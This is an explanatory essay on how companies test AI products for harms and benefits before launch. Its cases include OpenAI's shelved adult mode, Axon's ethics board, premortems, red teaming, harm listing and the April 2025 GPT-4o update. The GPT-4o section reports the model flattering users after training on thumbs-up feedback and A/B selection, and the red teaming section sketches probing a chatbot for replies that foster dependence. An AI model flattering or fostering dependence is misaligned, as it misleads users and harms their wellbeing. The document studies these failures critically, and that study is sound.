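The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several possible reasons for the decision. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Engineers had trouble training the model, because data with sexual content also led it to produce illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Some employees thought the project did not fit the company's mission. At least eight lawsuits alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and that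 week OpenAI had told investors that the lawsuits were among the main risks to its business. The company was also abandoning other consumer products, including its video generator, Sora.

The council's advice was probably not enough by itself to change OpenAI's plans. The company knew in January that every member opposed the launch, and it still intended to go ahead. Either something else changed its mind by late March, or the advice began to matter more as other problems accumulated.

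Some evidence suggests that the advice did matter. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it would delay a decision until it had done long-term research on how erotic conversations and "emotional attachments" affect users. The council had warned about very similar effects, and investors worried about reputation had no obvious reason to ask for such research. But OpenAI's own employees had raised similar concerns, so we can't tell from the statement whose objection persuaded the company. OpenAI may also have cited the research simply because it was the most respectable reason available.

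Publicity may have helped too. The Wall Street Journal's report appeared after the first postponement, while OpenAI was still saying that adult mode would come. After that, if a user came to harm, the public would know that the company had ignored a unanimous warning from experts it had chosen. That must have made launching riskier, although nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much. A public resignation would have had a similar effect, but the report left the council able to continue its work.

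No member is known to have resigned in protest. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that in February 2026, after the disagreement, the company was still working with the council on a feature that lets adults name someone for ChatGPT to notify if they may need support. Members who stay can keep improving such features. By June, OpenAI's page about the council listed only six people. It did not include Sara Johansen of Stanford or Andrew Przybylski of Oxford, who were among the original eight members listed in Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. OpenAI did not explain the change, which may have had nothing to do with adult mode. If either member left over adult mode, doing so quietly put no public pressure on the company.

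On 6 September 2026 the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content (Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026)). By then the hold had lasted more than five months. OpenAI has postponed the decision but has not ruled out a launch, so it could revive the project if research found little harm.

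The case is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a philosopher. Psychologists and clinicians predicted harm to users' health, which researchers can study and which lawyers and investors readily see as a risk. A philosopher might object to selling sexual companionship even to adults who were content with it. OpenAI could not answer that objection by measuring emotional attachment, and fewer investors would probably have supported it.

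### Whether advisers should be able to stop a release

Axon's board would have blocked the drone trial if its vote had been binding. The members might then have had no reason to resign, and Axon might still have had the same board when it decided to test face recognition again. OpenAI's council would have stopped adult mode in January if its vote had been binding, but the decision instead depended partly on investors and engineering problems.

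The main argument against a veto is that advisers would answer to hardly anyone for the consequences of blocking a useful product, while executives answer to shareholders, customers and courts for what a company sells. Four well-informed members of Axon's board thought that the drone trial should proceed. If they were right, a veto might have led to more fatal police shootings. Friedman's own view that suppliers should not decide how the police use such technology also counts against giving the final decision to a board that a supplier has appointed.

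A veto might not have prevented the dispute over schools. Axon asked the board about one use of the drone and announced another, and it announced plans to develop the drone, not to release it. A company that disliked a veto could deliberately do the same, or appoint advisers who were unlikely to use the veto.

A right to delay would be a more limited power. Axon could have agreed to give its board, say, 60 days to examine any new use of a product and publish an opinion before the company announced it. Smith would still have made the decision, but he could not have announced the school plan nine days after the Uvalde shooting. OpenAI could similarly let its council refer a unanimous objection to the Safety and Security Committee.

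## Testing a product for what could go wrong

Axon and OpenAI asked outsiders how their products might do harm. A product team can also look for problems itself by running a pressure test, which is a structured attempt to find flaws in the case for a product before its release. Most pressure tests produce failure scenarios, which describe how a product could break, how people could misuse it, or why it might not do what the company built it to do.

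A pressure test may help a team think of more risks, identify those most likely to cause serious harm, or change its decision. A team can do one without the others. It may list forty risks that are all trivial, or a company may hear about a serious problem and launch anyway, as OpenAI did when its testers felt uneasy about the flattering update. The table compares three methods.

| Method | Starting material | Who takes part | Output | What it tends to miss |
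|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | A plan | The project team | Reasons the project might fail, and changes to the plan | Harm to other people that would not make the project fail |
| Red teaming | A working model, and instructions on what to look for | Staff or outsiders who attack it | Bad answers, with the prompts that led to them | Effects that build up over months |
| Harm listing | A description of the product and its uses | The product team, sometimes helped by a language model | A list of people the product could hurt, and how | How likely each harm is |

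### Premortems

The psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem to draw out doubts that people keep to themselves. McDermott (2023) recalls a 2022 class in which Klein demonstrated the problem by giving participants time to read the agenda and then asking for questions or comments. Nobody spoke, though McDermott had noticed some oddities in the order of events.

In a premortem, the leader makes sure everyone knows the plan, then announces that the project has failed. *The Pre‐Mortem*, a summary of Klein's method for the US National Weather Service, suggests pretending to see the disaster in a crystal ball that does not show its cause. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of, including any they would normally leave out to be polite. The project manager reads out one reason, and the others take turns until the list is complete. The manager then looks for ways to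 strengthen the plan. The exercise takes about an hour.

Jason Collins' *The premortem* retells one of Klein's examples of a premortem. A team was developing algorithms for military planners, and someone who had previously said nothing pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers knew a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team adopted it, and the project succeeded. The premortem changed a decision here, but the story comes from Klein, who invented the method.

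The leader of a premortem asks for objections but does not choose them, so participants can raise doubts they really have. This makes them less like a devil's advocate who has been told what to argue. Nemeth's experiments might suggest that colleagues will discount objections a leader has asked for, but this concern may apply less to premortems.

If the team behind the companion chatbot held a premortem, a designer might write that users left because the chatbot forgot what they had told it. A lawyer might write that a teenager got past the age check. Probably nobody would write that users loved the chatbot and stopped seeing their friends, because the company would count that as a success. The leader could define failure more broadly, but would have to think to do so beforehand.

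Much of the premortem's reputation rests on a claim in Klein's *Performing a Project Premortem* that prospective hindsight, or imagining that an event has already happened, improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Klein was citing a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins points out that the study actually found that people who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the study supports the claim that people think of more risks, but not that the additional risks are correct.

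Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, asked 178 university students to assess a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu, each using one of five procedures. Imagining that the plan had failed, which is called a premortem, reduced students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or only cons. After students suggested solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group. A drop in confidence is useful if people were too confident. But confidence ratings don't measure whether the students found more risks or the right ones, or whether officials would have changed the plan, so the study doesn't directly support any of the three benefits.

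Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in an experiment with 53 students. Students who imagined that a plan had succeeded did not differ from a control group. This study also measured confidence, along with how well students felt they understood the plan. It did not measure the risks they found.

The best evidence that premortems help people find the right risks is an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), which Collins also describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either brainstorming or premortems. The teams had 45 minutes to examine a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had used only a contact fuse. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used.

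The premortem teams found more risks that the judges considered both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also more likely to identify serious risks that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on. The experiment therefore supports the claim that premortems help teams find the right risks. It also suggests that they improve plans on paper, though no manager had to delay a launch. The results may not apply to chatbots, because an engineering fault in a torpedo is quite different from a chatbot's effect on someone's friendships.

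A premortem can also encourage people to make excuses. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran four studies with 2,345 people, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, pursued health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but participants more often blamed their imagined failure on things they could not control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to act to improve their results. This is evidence against the claim that premortems change what people do, although the participants worked on their own tasks, not in teams. If a product team similarly writes "users ignored our warnings", its leader could ask what the team had done to make that likely.

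### Red teaming for social harm

A red team concerned with security might try to make the companion chatbot reveal another user's conversations, while one concerned with social harm looks for answers that could damage users' relationships or demean a group of people. The company provides a working model and instructions. Red teamers talk to the model the way different kinds of users might, save the worst answers, and explain what is wrong with them. After the product team makes repairs, the red teamers test it again.

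For example, a red teamer might play a widower who is thinking of cancelling his daughter's visit so he can talk to the chatbot. If the chatbot replied that it would love to have him to itself, the red teamer would report that. A bereavement counsellor might think of this test sooner than a security engineer would, so the choice of red teamers affects what they find.

A red teamer's instructions also matter, because someone told to look for hate speech may not report an answer that encourages dependence. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) examines how instructions frame the task. It uses past exercises and simulations with language models but no human participants, so the simulations apply more directly to automated red teaming than to human red teamers. The paper also warns that people who review the output of automated attacks see much the same harmful material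 as people who carry out attacks by hand.

Red teaming has an advantage over the other two methods because a bad answer from the actual model proves that the fault exists, but judging the fault's importance is harder. Everyone can agree that the chatbot has failed if it reveals a private conversation, but they may disagree about whether an affectionate reply encourages dependence. Even OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed about which answers were acceptable.

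One bad answer also doesn't show how common the fault is. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people whose job was to evaluate systems based on language models for *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025). They asked about representational harms, such as answers that stereotype or demean a social group. The interviewees often could not use the publicly available measuring tools, either because the tools did not measure what they needed or because of practical or institutional barriers. The interviews suggest that a team may find a demeaning answer and still not know whether it is rare, though they don't show how well red teaming works.

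The widower's daughter isn't part of the conversation, and a red teamer who tests the chatbot for an afternoon can't see what a year of such conversations does to the family.

### Listing the people a product could hurt

In a harm-listing exercise, the team describes the product and its intended uses, then lists possible misuses and everyone the product could affect, including people who never use it. For each group, the team writes down what could go wrong and what might prevent it. For the companion chatbot, the list might include users, their families, and an abusive husband who reads his wife's conversations.

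Microsoft's template for assessing the impact of AI systems includes a version of this exercise. For each of several fairness goals, the team names the people affected, chooses which demographic groups to give priority, and explains how the system might affect them. If the team thinks a goal does not apply, it writes "N/A", so it can skip a goal because it failed to imagine how the system might harm people.

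A longer checklist won't necessarily catch more problems. According to *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020), even well-researched checklists tend to be too general and often don't account for differences among technologies and among the people they affect. The paper recommends exploring a wide range of people, uses, outputs and types of harm.

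Language models can now suggest entries for the list. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a system that combines types of harm with the people a product affects, writes a story for each combination, and selects surprising and severe ones. In one story, software that schedules lift repairs gives low priority to an accessible lift because only one disabled employee uses it. The lift breaks down and traps him for hours.

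Nahar and colleagues tested these "sticky stories" on 29 people who worked with machine learning, most of whom were not especially interested in responsible AI. Each looked for two kinds of harm in a project of their own, first without stories and then with either sticky stories or plainer ones from a simple prompt.

| Average result | Plainer stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
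| Minutes on the second task, with stories | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The experiment supports the claim that vivid stories help people think of more kinds of risk. It does not show that these risks are likely, because the researchers counted the harms people listed without testing whether the projects would probably cause them. The system also favours dramatic stories. In a separate check, done mostly by a language model, 89 per cent of the sticky stories were relevant to the product, compared with 98 per cent of the plainer ones.

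Two months later, the researchers asked 25 participants whether they had changed anything, and nine replied. All six who had read sticky stories described changes, such as collecting data from a more diverse group or checking labels more strictly. The three who had read plainer stories reported vague plans or no changes. The sticky stories may have affected decisions, but people who had made changes may also have been more willing to reply.

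Other tools use past incidents. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that compares a new product with 2,034 incidents, using features such as its technology, purpose and users. It shows the five closest matches and generates scenarios in which something similar happens again. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, it recommended a case in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. A simpler system that compared only the wording of descriptions recommended a case about a dispute over the data used to train an image generator.

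OpenAI's GPT-4o chose the new system's recommendation in 212 of 246 comparisons. The researchers had trained the system on relevance scores from the same model, so the comparisons partly measured how well the system had learned to match those scores. A human rater agreed with GPT-4o in 86 per cent of a sample of 50 comparisons, which makes the result more credible. The comparisons give some support to the claim that the tool finds relevant risks, but a relevant incident may not happen again.

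Tang and colleagues also asked 21 graduate students and researchers to plan a risk assessment, use the tool, and revise their plans. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 scales, including completeness and confidence. The study had no control group, so a second attempt might have improved the plans without the tool. It also did not test whether a company would change a product.

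A team can also compare its list with failures that have already happened. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected publicly reported problems with language model applications and found that misinformation was the most common hazard. A team that has listed many unusual attacks but not misinformation should probably review its list. But this comparison won't catch harms that nobody reports, such as a user gradually losing touch with friends.

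### Starting from a company's nightmares

In May 2026 Reid Blackman, a former philosophy professor who advises companies on AI ethics, proposed in Harvard Business Review that companies begin with their "ethical nightmares", the worst things their use of AI could lead to. Chuck Gallagher's *AI Ethics Programs Are Failing* (2026) summarises the proposal as replacing a focus on values with a focus on outcomes.

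Blackman explains his reasons in an interview, People Managing People's *Why Traditional AI Risk Frameworks Are Breaking Down*. He used to advise companies to choose values such as fairness and turn them into procedures. But executives gave contradictory answers when he asked what fair AI looked like, and the procedures bored them. The fastest policy approval he saw at a large company took nine months, and by then the technology had changed. He found it much easier to get people to agree on what would be terrible. For instance, a personnel manager can say that it would be a nightmare to discover that the company's software had systematically kept women over 40 from getting interviews.

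In his method, a company works out what the nightmares are, what resources it has to avoid them, and how it will train people to use those resources. A team from different departments, ideally with someone from the software's supplier, fills in a worksheet and scores each nightmare for likelihood and impact. The team also plans how to monitor the system after release. A company can try the method with two or three teams for ten weeks before deciding whether to expand it.

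The small scale is sensible, and so is including people who don't write software. But in the interview, Blackman, who sells this service, supports the method with his experience with clients, not a controlled trial. That experience is weak evidence that the method helps people name serious risks and agree on them. It doesn't show that they find risks they would otherwise have missed or cancel more bad launches.

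The method also leaves out harms that nobody would call a nightmare. Suppose ten million people use the companion chatbot and each spends an hour less with friends every week. That might be a greater loss than many scandals, but it would involve no single terrible day to imagine. A team using the method to look for disasters also has little reason to ask what would happen if the product worked.

Teams still need values to decide what counts as a nightmare. Blackman includes reputational and legal disasters as well as ethical ones, and the biggest legal or reputational threat may not be the most serious ethical one. A lawsuit from a rich customer might frighten executives more than serious harm to people who can't afford a lawyer. Since his teams consist of employees and perhaps a supplier, the people most at risk may have nobody on the team to speak for them.

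### When the exercise becomes a ritual

All these exercises face the objection that they can make a launch look responsible without making it safer. The argument has four premises.

1. The company has effectively decided to launch before the exercise begins.
2. The team knows that managers do not want to hear about a risk that would delay the launch.
3. The team therefore lists mainly risks that it can easily fix or accept.
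4. The company can then tell customers, regulators and itself that it has examined the risks.

If all four premises are true, the exercise may be worse than nothing, because it makes people more confident in a decision it could not have changed. Premise 1 is often plausible, since the ethics staff Ali and colleagues interviewed frequently saw products only shortly before release. But the argument fails where a company runs the exercise early and is willing to change its plans.

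Before their experiment, Nahar and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing meetings at an organisation that had put considerable effort into responsible AI. One team filled in its assessment templates afterwards, and only to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately answered that the project had none. These people may simply have thought the forms were irrelevant, so a team can treat an exercise as a formality even without a launch deadline.

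The usual reply is that every important finding needs an owner and a recorded decision. Product on Purpose's *Premortem* (2026), a guide for practitioners, calls a premortem "theater" if nobody acts on its results. It recommends giving each major cause of failure a warning sign, a remedy, an owner and a "kill criterion", a condition agreed in advance for stopping the project. For the companion chatbot, the warning sign might be the share of users who talk to it for more than three hours a day. The head of product might have to stop accepting new users if that share passed 5 per cent. If managers launched without such a limit, they would have to record who made that decision and why.

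The owner should be a person, even if a language model helped to write the list. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers described an AI system as an employee, managers found 18 per cent fewer errors, and the accountability they assigned to individuals fell by 9 percentage points. The study was not about product launches, but a manager might similarly feel less responsible for a risk that "the AI" had already reviewed.

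Naming an owner doesn't give that person the power to delay a launch, and managers who worry about lawsuits may write their reasons vaguely. None of the studies above tested whether naming owners and writing down decisions leads companies to release safer products, and the Product on Purpose guide acknowledges that no strong evidence shows premortems improve final outcomes. The reason to keep a record is that it lets a board or regulator find out later who knew about a risk and why they accepted it.

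Open University Business School's *The pre-mortem mindset* offers another defence, arguing that the main benefit is often a culture in which people challenge plans, rather than the prediction of any particular failure. An exercise that changed nothing this time might still make it easier for someone to object next time. But it could also discourage objections, because employees who see managers ignore every finding may stop mentioning problems.

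## Testing a product for what could go right

A team that has listed every way its companion chatbot could fail still doesn't know what would follow if the chatbot worked. Asking "what could go right?" may sound like an invitation to write an advertisement, but it combines three serious questions:

- Is the promised benefit real, who would get it, and is it larger than the benefit of the alternatives?
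- What follows if the product works and nearly everyone uses it?
- What good do people lose if the company delays the product or never builds it?

The answers may conflict. The chatbot might comfort a widower, but a town where most people confide in chatbots might become lonelier. If the company waits months to find out, the widower spends that time alone.

### Checking the promised benefit

Axon's ethics board developed a procedure for checking benefits three years before most of its members resigned. Axon AI Ethics Board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) calls it the Product Evaluation Framework. It examines one possible use of a product at a time, in four steps:

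1. Describe the use without settling every detail of the design.
2. Assess the possible benefits, including unintended ones.
3. Assess the possible costs, including unintended ones.
4. Look for design features that would increase the benefits and reduce the costs.

A new design feature may send the reviewers back to an earlier step. They can also stop at step 2 if they can't find a meaningful benefit, as the board did in some of its own discussions.

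For step 2, the board asked what problem the product was supposed to solve, how serious that problem was, and how certain the technology was to solve it, including whether anyone had evaluated the technology, whether its benefits would be spread evenly, and how people might evade it. Reviewers also looked for secondary benefits, such as fewer arrests for minor offences. The board considered the community to be Axon's real customer, so reviewers could not simply say that the police needed the product. If a camera saved officers time, for example, someone still had to explain how that benefited the public.

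The guidance on costs covers misuse, extra arrests, privacy, bias, transparency and legal rights. It also covers whether police might gradually extend the product to new purposes and how Axon's competitors would respond, both of which matter most if the product succeeds.

The board tried the framework on three possible uses of face recognition in body cameras. In one, the police stop a driver who has forgotten her licence, and the camera identifies her. This saves her a trip to the police station, which seems an obvious benefit. But the board didn't know how often officers took drivers to the station just to confirm who they were. Members with police experience asked informally and heard that it might be fairly common. The board still wanted to know how common it was and how officers already dealt with it. If officers could find the driver's photograph by typing in her name, face recognition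 would add little.

The members then considered scanning a driver's face only with her consent. They doubted that this safeguard would be enough, because people often don't feel free to refuse a police officer. A body camera's battery could not power continuous scanning for a whole shift, so an officer would probably have to start each scan. As another safeguard, Axon could require the officer to state a reason or get a supervisor's approval at that point.

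The board didn't approve or reject this use. It concluded that developers should have evidence of a benefit before anyone discusses the drawbacks, and that reviewers of police technology should always ask "compared to what?"

Requiring evidence first prevents a company from justifying a loss of privacy with a benefit that may not exist. But a strict version of this rule could block any new product whose benefits only a trial can reveal. Axon's armed drone raised this difficulty because nobody could observe how officers would use a weapon that did not yet exist. A more workable rule would require a company to show before development that the problem it wants to address exists and is large, and then to show in a trial that the product reduces it.

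The companion chatbot's benefit also depends on who else the user could talk to. A housebound woman who wakes at three in the morning may have nobody, while a student may have flatmates in the next room. To compare the chatbot with a telephone befriending service, the company could randomly offer lonely volunteers one or the other. Months later, it could ask how lonely they felt and how often they saw other people, since asking only whether they liked the chatbot would not show whether it had helped them.

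The board said reasonable people could reach different answers using its framework. It urged Axon to turn the framework into checklists for engineers and product managers. Axon's staff seemed receptive, but the report came too early to show whether they used the framework.

### What happens if nearly everyone uses it

A trial with volunteers can't show what would happen if the chatbot became part of ordinary life. *The Tarot Cards of Tech*, a free card deck from the design company Artefact, contains questions that help a team imagine this. The table applies five of them to the chatbot.

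| Card | Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| The Smash Hit | How might a community change if 80 per cent of its residents used the product? | The bereavement group closes because too few people come, even though some residents still want it. |
| The Radio Star | Who or what disappears if the product succeeds? | Volunteers stop telephoning lonely people. |
| The Siren | What would using it too much look like? | A user turns down invitations to keep talking to the chatbot. |
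| The BFFs | Does it take over a role that a person used to fill? | A daughter no longer hears about her father's worries. |
| The Service Dog | What if the product existed only to help a neglected group? | A version for housebound people helps them arrange visits. |

Artefact intends the cards to reveal opportunities as well as harms, and the last answer might describe a better product than the original. All the answers are guesses, and a team can't learn from the cards which are likely.

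An ordinary trial would never reveal the closure of the bereavement group. If the company tests the chatbot on 5,000 people scattered across a country, their local groups will carry on as before. Offering it to most people in one small town would be more informative. But that would also affect residents who refused to take part, so the company would need more than its users' consent.

Some organisations already set aside time to imagine success. *Pre-mortems* (2018), a post on a British government blog about digital health, describes a two-hour workshop for a team about to test a new service. The organiser asked participants to imagine that it was winter 2020 and the service had been running for six months. One group spent half an hour describing a disaster, while the other described a triumph and how it had improved people's lives. Each group then heard the other's story and tried to make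 it more extreme. The participants voted for the top three risks and the top three opportunities, and planned specific actions for each. The team soon carried out a couple of these actions.

This workshop treated success only as good news. A simple change would be to have the group that hears the success story ask who is worse off because the service worked. Just imagining success may not make a team more careful, since in the experiment by Keysor and colleagues it did not lower students' confidence.

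### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it flatter users but did well on the company's own measures of success. Engineers prepared many versions of the update, with changes to the model's memory, the freshness of its data, and its use of feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI later said that each change had looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery under control.

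Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that the versions of ChatGPT with the best scores for intelligence and safety went into A/B tests, and that one known as HH did best, since users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. The offline evaluations generally looked good too, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

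OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off because it prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly. Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team had created a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI knew that some of its expert testers were uneasy, and it launched HH because the users in the trial liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

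The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the idea "has potential". On Sunday OpenAI decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

That version, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman admitted that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because returning to an older version would have meant losing GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. ChatGPT therefore continued to flatter people after the rollback, though less blatantly.

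The A/B test could hardly have caught the mistake, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A thumbs up shows that someone liked an answer when they read it. If training teaches a model to win approval by flattering people, a test of approval will make the flattery look like an improvement. A/B tests can also change a product's behavior on their own. If a company tries many versions and keeps the ones people return to most often, it will gradually select for whatever brings them back, even if no engineer trained the model to do that.

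Anyone writing a success scenario would have started from the test results and imagined that users loved this version and consulted it every day about their marriages, their health and their business plans. They would then have asked what happens to someone whose adviser nearly always agrees. OpenAI said afterwards that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

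Some OpenAI researchers had already studied heavy use with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This was a reason not to treat frequent use as evidence of benefit, though it doesn't prove that ChatGPT harmed them, since unhappy people may use it more.

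The researchers published the findings in March 2025, a month before the update. One idea from the study was to encourage people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the safety researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team to do this, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI shelved the idea until it learned, months later, how badly some users had been affected. The researchers had asked how a successful product would affect its users, but OpenAI didn't act on what they found in time.

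An earlier warning came from Replika, an app for creating AI friends that ran on OpenAI's technology in 2020. Many users fell in love with their AI friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, thought the arrangement was risky, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together. Krueger later said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

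### What has changed since the rollback

Besides promising sycophancy tests and stricter launch rules, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations.

PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér* reported in October 2026 that, by the company's own figures, sycophantic answers in targeted tests fell from 14.5 per cent with GPT-4o to less than 6 per cent with GPT-5. In early measurements of real use, they fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the figures don't cover later models. They also don't show which of the promised changes caused the drop.

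Outside researchers found GPT-5 safer too. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University judged it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT group that had worked with OpenAI found that it responded much better in simulated crises, though it still had trouble when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

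The improvement at OpenAI may not extend to the rest of the industry. In May 2025, experts told Fortune that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem with no easy fix. Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* describes a later Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models over several years. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but three got worse, including the tendency to agree with users. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reports complaints that ChatGPT itself is as sycophantic as ever, although the writer's five informal tests suggested otherwise.

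### The arithmetic of scale

Even a test that measures the right thing can miss a rare harm that will affect many people if the product succeeds. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, and the company tests it on 5,000 people. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of them is harmed is 0.9999 to the power of 5,000, or about 61 per cent. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, and the same rate would have harmed 50,000 of them.

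| People in the test | Expected number harmed | Chance that the test includes no case |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.5 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 10 | Less than 0.01% |

A team can choose the size of a test by dividing three by the lowest rate of harm among its users that would be unacceptable. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means testing with 30,000 people, which gives about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case.

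The rule is optimistic because it assumes that the harm appears during the test. If only a tenth of cases appear within two weeks, a two-week test of 5,000 people has a 95 per cent chance of detecting no cases.

It also assumes that someone will recognise a case, which may be hard if the problem is already common. Suppose 20 in every 10,000 people would have a mental health crisis in a given period without using the chatbot, and the chatbot raises this to 21. A single crisis in the test would not show that the chatbot caused it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard, the company would need to compare roughly 3.2 million people who used the chatbot with 3.2 million who did not.

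After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that about 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that meant about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Many of those with signs of psychosis or mania might have been ill without ChatGPT, so these aren't counts of people it harmed.

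At a rate of 0.07 per cent, a test of 5,000 people would include three or four users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, who would be easy to overlook in a summary of ratings and return visits. A larger test would not necessarily have helped, because OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress before the April launch. It would not have revealed the flattery either, because flattery was common and more testers would only have shown that more people liked it.

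### What is lost if a company waits

A review that counts only the harms of releasing a product, even rare ones, will nearly always favour delay. But delay can harm people too. The four members of Axon's board who supported the drone trial, for example, thought it might save people the police would otherwise shoot.

The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks academic ethics encourages this imbalance. Academics usually criticise and identify risks. Lazar says peer reviewers often accept speculation about a technology's future harms, but a scholar who imagines a good use for it can expect more resistance. He thinks ethicists should overcome this bias, because general-purpose AI can do many things but people will use it only for those someone has thought of. An ethicist who objects to selling lonely people a chatbot that keeps them talking could also propose one that helps them find company. Lazar bases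 his claim about academics on his experience of the field, not a survey, but his point about imagination would hold even if reviewers were fairer than he thinks.

In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public about the possible benefits and harms of AI. Their 295 participants, all in the United States, read about one technology resembling current generative AI and a more capable version five to ten years in the future. They suggested uses for each and chose the one they thought AI would change most. They described its benefits, the harm it might do if people misused it, and the harm it might do if it worked badly. Then they described who would lose and who would gain if nobody ever built it. Finally, they said whether developers should build it.

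Some of the answers apply directly to companion chatbots. One participant wrote that without the technology, people would lose "an opportunity to address their loneliness". But 13.2 per cent thought that if their chosen application were not built, people would interact with and depend on each other more. One person said that having to ask for help might "bring us together". A company that asked only about its product's harms and benefits might never hear this argument, because it concerns what people would do without the product.

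The participants also rated the size of each harm and benefit, and 83 per cent supported building their chosen application. Mun and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each rating was associated with support for building it, holding the other ratings constant.

| Rating | Association with support for building |
|---|---|
| Harm of not building | 0.27 |
| Benefit of building | 0.16 |
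| Harm from misuse | −0.08 |
| Harm from poor performance | −0.12 |
| Benefit of not building | −0.20 |

The ratings for not building had the strongest positive and negative associations with people's final opinions, while the associations for misuse and poor performance were not clearly different from zero. A survey limited to the harms and benefits of building would therefore have missed much of what was associated with those opinions.

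This doesn't show that thinking about lost benefits changed anyone's mind. People who already favoured an application may have rated its absence as more harmful. The questions about not building also came just before the final choice, so they may have been fresh in people's minds. The gap between 0.27 and 0.16 is not large compared with the uncertainty of about 0.07 in each estimate. In addition, 16.6 per cent of participants saw no harm in not building their application, and Mun and colleagues suggest that such harms may not exist or may be harder to imagine.

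A company that consults the public in this way could still ignore the answers. *Power to the People?* (2022) discusses "participation-washing", which includes using participants' voices to support a decision already made. A company could guard against this by publishing the answers and explaining any decision that goes against them.

Product teams can estimate the harm of a delay by asking who is waiting, what help they have now, and how many of them the product would benefit. Suppose a trial shows that for every 100 housebound users, the chatbot relieves severe loneliness in five whom a befriending service would not have helped. If 200,000 such people would use it, a three-month delay would leave 10,000 of them severely lonely for three more months. If the chatbot also seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, releasing it would harm about 20 people in this group. The company can use these figures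 to compare the relief it would postpone with the harm it would cause, but they don't settle the decision, since serious harm may be permanent while most of the 10,000 could still get relief later. They are also a reason to offer the chatbot first to the people who stand to gain most.

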